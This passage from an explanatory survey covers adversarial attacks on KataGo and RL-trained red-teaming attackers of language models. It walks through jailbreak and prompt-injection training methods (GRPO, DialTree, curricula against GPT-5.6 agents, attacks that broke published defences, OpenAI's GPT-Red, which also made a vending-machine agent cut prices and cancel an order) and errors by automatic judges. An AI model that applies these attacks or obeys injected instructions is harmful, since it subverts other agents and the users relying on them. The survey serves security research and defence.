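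The defence also made the program weaker. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66% of its games against the defended one.

The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause, but it does not show that transformers take little compute to attack. Training the adversary took 2,632 V100 days in total, compared with only 563 for the victim. Most of the adversary's total was earlier training against KataGo, and adapting it to the transformer took about 410 V100 days. The victim was also weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of top human players. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer with 512 visits without any further training, which is perhaps more telling.

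Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that mostly plays copies of itself rarely encounters a ring under attack, and neither player has learned to exploit one. In their iterated defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims, so they suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less compute.

### KataGo's defences in 2026

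In a March 2026 interview with Go Magic, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu reports that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. The remedy is still to add examples by hand. He considers the underlying problem unsolved because the positions vary in too many ways to cover, including the size of the ring, the number of empty points beside each group, and whether several groups are fighting at once.

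Wu gives an example of a rule that normally works but can fail on a ring. A group is safe if it encloses two *eyes*, empty points that the opponent cannot fill. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is false. But when a group loops back on itself, two eyes that look false can keep it alive. Humans also get this wrong at first but can usually learn it from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

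KataGo keeps improving in other ways. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, and the release notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers. According to the Go analysis service AI Sensei's announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, KataGo has since gained transformer networks that misread complicated fights less often.

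There appears to be no published attack on these networks yet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer learned only from its own games, without hand-picked cyclic positions, so its failure does not show how a transformer trained on years of such examples would do. Finding out would require training a new adversary against one of the finished networks, as with self-driving cars.

### What the adversaries could query

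The robot and Go adversaries differed in how they learned about the victim's behaviour:

| | Simulated robots | KataGo (cyclic attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the victim | Its behaviour in matches | Its network's move probabilities in any position |
| Weaker versions to practise on | None | 10 earlier versions |
| Planning before each move | None | Tree search with 600 visits |
| Training cost | About 8 hours on 4 processor cores | 2,223 V100 days |
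| Share of the victim's training | 1.5–2.9% of time steps | 10–14% of compute, under 2% of games |

In both attacks, the adversary needed a similar share of the experience used to train its victim. The adversary trained against KataGo used a much larger share of its victim's training compute because its later games were against victims that searched tens of thousands of positions per move.

Nobody has trained the same Go adversary with and without access to the victim's network, so how much the queries saved has not been measured directly. Without queries, the adversary would have had to learn its own model of KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues note that attackers of simulated robots needed tens of millions of time steps to learn such a model, and they expect Go to need more. Assuming a typical game lasts about 350 moves, the adversary's million or so training games would have supplied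 well over 100 million of KataGo's moves. A black-box attack may therefore be feasible, but the adversary would predict KataGo's replies poorly at first, and it would have to relearn part of its model whenever the curriculum moved to a new version of KataGo.

The queries can matter during play as well as in training. Without any search, the atari adversary won 13% of its games against the program with iterated training, compared with 81% when it searched against a victim with 512 visits. The gap combines the benefits of planning ahead and knowing the victim's likely replies, which the experiment does not separate.

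Some methods avoid training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, presents MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which trained players go wrong, without using gradients or compute-intensive tree search. But an opponent can exploit such a situation only if it can make that situation arise. Wang and colleagues make a similar criticism of a separate attack from around the same time, in which Lan and colleagues made KataGo, running with fewer than 50 visits, play poorly by adding two adversarially chosen moves to the board. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win.

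## Attackers of language models trained by policy search

An attacker of a language model can write anything, whereas a Go adversary chooses among at most 361 points and a pass. Developers pay people to attack their models before release, a practice called *red teaming*, and also train language models to do it. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to make the victim produce something its developer has forbidden. In a *prompt injection*, an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file, hoping someone else's AI agent will read and follow them.

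### Conversations as a Markov decision process

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *RedRFT* (2025) treats the text so far as the state and the attacker's next token as the action. When an attack takes several turns, it is often simpler to treat the whole conversation as the state and the attacker's next message as the action. The victim's reply then determines the next state. *There are Levels to It* (2025) writes the transition probability as a product over the tokens v₁, v₂, … of that reply:

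T(s′ | s, a) = Π P(v_i | s, a, v₁, …, v_{i−1})

Here P is the victim's probability for each token, and s′ is the conversation so far followed by the attacker's message and the victim's reply. A frozen victim is again part of the environment.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 strings of 20 tokens. At 35 tokens there are 10^175, more than the number of board positions in Go. A coarse grid does not help, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

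### Starting from a pretrained model

Almost all possible messages are nonsense, but a pretrained language model already gives most of its probability to readable text. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is the kind of policy that policy gradient methods adjust. An attacker that starts from this model can therefore begin with sensible messages and learn which ones work, without computing a maximum over all possible messages.

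The gradient of the victim's network, which worked well against Atari players, is less useful against language models because a small step along it rarely lands on an actual word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such attacks on text are still unreliable.

Perez and colleagues helped start this line of work in 2022 by having one language model write test questions for another, while a classifier flagged the bad replies. Many recent attackers learn with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which avoids the cost of training PPO's critic. The attacker makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt with reward r gets the score

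A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 32 attempts succeed, each success scores 2.65 and each failure −0.38. Training then makes the successful messages more likely.

### Attacks that take several turns

A reward at the end of a conversation does not show which message was responsible for it. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with DialTree, a method that has no value function. At each turn, the attacker tries up to four messages from the same point in the conversation. If two branches share their first three messages and only one succeeds, the updates to the shared messages roughly cancel, so most of the credit goes to the messages that differ.

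The attacker trained only against a model with one billion parameters, yet it succeeded in 81.5% of tests across 12 other models, 44.2 percentage points more than the best earlier method. In a smaller experiment, using the tree raised the success rate by 9.8 points. Without the step that discards malformed and off-topic messages, the success rate fell by 25 points. It also fell slightly when conversations grew from five turns to seven, perhaps because the reward came too late to guide the early messages.

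A learned value function can indicate where a conversation is heading before anything bad happens. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) have a judge model score every turn from 0 to 1 for a behaviour such as flattery or blackmail. Working backward from the last turn, they compute each turn's value as V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′), with γ = 0.9. If three turns score 0, 0 and 0.8, their values are 0.648, 0.72 and 0.8. They then fit a linear formula to predict these values from the victim's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes the conversation.

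Their search keeps the four most promising conversations at each turn and tries two new messages in each. Over 18 behaviours and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, it raised the average peak score by 0.22 to 0.34 compared with Petri, an auditing tool that leaves such decisions to the attacking model. Most of the gain came from following several conversations at once, since choosing the four at random still raised the score by 0.15 to 0.24. Choosing them by learned values added another 0.06 to 0.10, about as much as using a large judge model, which needed 288 extra calls per audit. Values learned from a small model's conversations worked equally well on larger models, which helps when a new victim rarely misbehaves. The method requires access to the victim's activations.

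These values don match the goal of the search, because they add up scores over turns while the audit counts only the highest score. A conversation that scores 0.3 on each of 12 turns has a starting value of 2.15, while one that scores 0 until a 1 on the last turn has a starting value of only 0.31, though it ends in a much worse failure. Backing up the maximum instead of the sum, much as reachability solvers record the closest approach to a crash, would reduce this problem.

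### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the scores are zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K

For K = 32, this is 28% when p is 1% but only 0.3% when p is 1 in 10,000.

One remedy is a graded reward, which plays the same role as the miss distance in aircraft tests. *Learning to Inject* (2026) uses a model to compare each attempt with the best one so far, so an attempt can earn some reward without succeeding. Nasr and colleagues score some attempts by how likely the victim was to produce the target text. But graded rewards can mislead the attacker. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which exploited the victim's tendency to echo text and revealed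 little about the defence.

Another remedy is to train the attacker on easier victims first, as was done with the KataGo adversary. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small attacker to inject prompts into agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Attackers trained directly against these models with two existing methods never succeeded. After training on a series of increasingly robust victims, the new attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had never trained against.

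The choice of victims matters because the attacker must already beat the next victim occasionally when training against it begins. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the success rate against Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%. Going from GPT-5-nano to Terra without Luna in between gave a success rate of 1.6%.

Single attempts against Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 45% of cases. If all cases were equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would be 87%. The attacker therefore seems to succeed often on some cases and hardly ever on others, so a tester can't calculate the success rate over many attempts from the average success rate of one.

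### When every attack is the same

An attacker that has found one trick can get the full reward by repeating it, and policy search trains it to use that trick more and more often. The attack still gives a valid lower bound on the victim's vulnerability, but a developer who fixes that weakness may leave others open.

Curiosity-driven red teaming (2024) added a reward for novelty. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) instead generate a varied list of goals before looking for attacks. In *Active Attacks* (2025), an attacker trained with PPO and a novelty bonus still settled on a single category of harm, while one that moved from easy weaknesses to harder ones covered 6 of 11 categories. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that rewarding variety slightly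 reduced success on tasks like those in training and increased it on others, but made training collapse under some settings.

An attacker can also earn a novelty bonus by rewording the same trick. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters for defence. It used two existing attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to generate training data for the same small model. PISmith succeeded in 69% of its attempts during training and RL-Hammer in 33%, but training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time after the model had trained on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's. The comparison involves only two attackers, which differ in other ways, so it does not prove that lack of variety was the cause.

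Their own method breaks successful attacks into recurring components and gives a bonus for attacks that the known components cannot explain. Against the three models they hardened this way, attacks that adapted to the victim's replies succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks.

Training the victim alongside the attacker also pushes the attacker to find new attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues do this with GRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the defender delays the loss of variety in attacks but does not prevent it.

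### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their reinforcement learning attacker knew how each defence worked. In each session it made five attempts, seeing the victim's response and a score after each one, and GRPO compared 32 sessions per task. The team used this attacker on four defences:

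| Defence | How it works | Result of the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized to block harmful requests | 98% success |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known jailbreaks | 100% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known prompt injections | Success in every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a detector from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

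Against the other eight defences, they used a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote promising attempts. They chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, so the results do not show whether reinforcement learning is stronger than search.

The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against most combinations of model and defence, but its success rate varied widely between models. Against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, the search succeeded in 75% of cases, while a standard attack template never succeeded. Spotlighting, a defence that marks which text to trust, reduced the search's success rate to 47%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting only reduced the rate from 100% to 99%. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to overcome GPT-5 Mini as well.

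The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. Pooling the participants favours the humans, since the search had only one run per scenario. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker for the agent in the Atlas web browser. The harmful tasks can take tens or hundreds of steps, and the reward comes only at the end. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it suits delayed rewards and partly because the attacker improves as the underlying language models do.

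Before committing to an attack, OpenAI's attacker can test it in a simulator that returns the victim's full reasoning and actions. This gives it an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the victim's reasoning. It found strategies that human red teamers had missed, and OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against those strategies and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI gave no success rates from before or after this training, so its account doesn't show how much safer the agent became.

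In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a successor, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. They trained the attacker against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, using about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and completing their original task, so a defender could not win by refusing to do anything.

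According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The announcement does not give the number of attempts each side made, so these figures are hard to compare with the human successes in Nasr and colleagues' competition. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then made the real machine cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

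OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections, although The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a rate of about 3.8% for "stronger" ones. The 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker the model was trained against. As with the defended versions of KataGo, a better test is to train a new attacker against the finished model. Yin and colleagues did this two months later with two other GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, and got far higher attack success rates. They also used different tasks and allowed ten attempts, so their results don't contradict OpenAI's figure, but they do show that it is weak evidence of resistance to new attackers.

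### Errors by the automatic judge

A simulator can measure whether two aircraft came too close, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgment. When there are thousands of replies, another program usually judges them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 papers, covers judges that range from programs that match refusal phrases to GPT-4o. An attack gives a lower bound only if the failures it finds are real, and an attacker trained on a judge's scores will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the victim's.

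Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time. If an attack makes 100 attempts and counts as successful when the judge flags any reply, it will appear to succeed 87% of the time against a victim whose replies are all harmless.

A tester can correct for this by having people check a sample of the flagged replies. If the judge flags one reply per case in 60% of cases, and 70% of those replies are harmful, the corrected success rate is 42%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which an attack that makes many attempts and keeps the best ranked strongest before this correction and weakest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per case instead of stopping at the first.

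The choice of judge can also change which victim looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an experiment in which a jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. Judges can miss real failures too. For another jailbreak, the success rate was zero on every model when measured by matching phrases, but up to 43% under a different judge.

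Using separate judges for training and testing makes it harder for the attacker to exploit one judge's quirks. Guo and colleagues trained DialTree with a small classifier and tested it with GPT-4o. On 132 replies, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of three people (Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, two judges may still share some errors.

Success is easier to verify when the attacker wants an agent to do something specific, such as send an email, because a program can check whether the agent did it. But the automatic checks in Nasr and colleagues' competition sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle the appeals.
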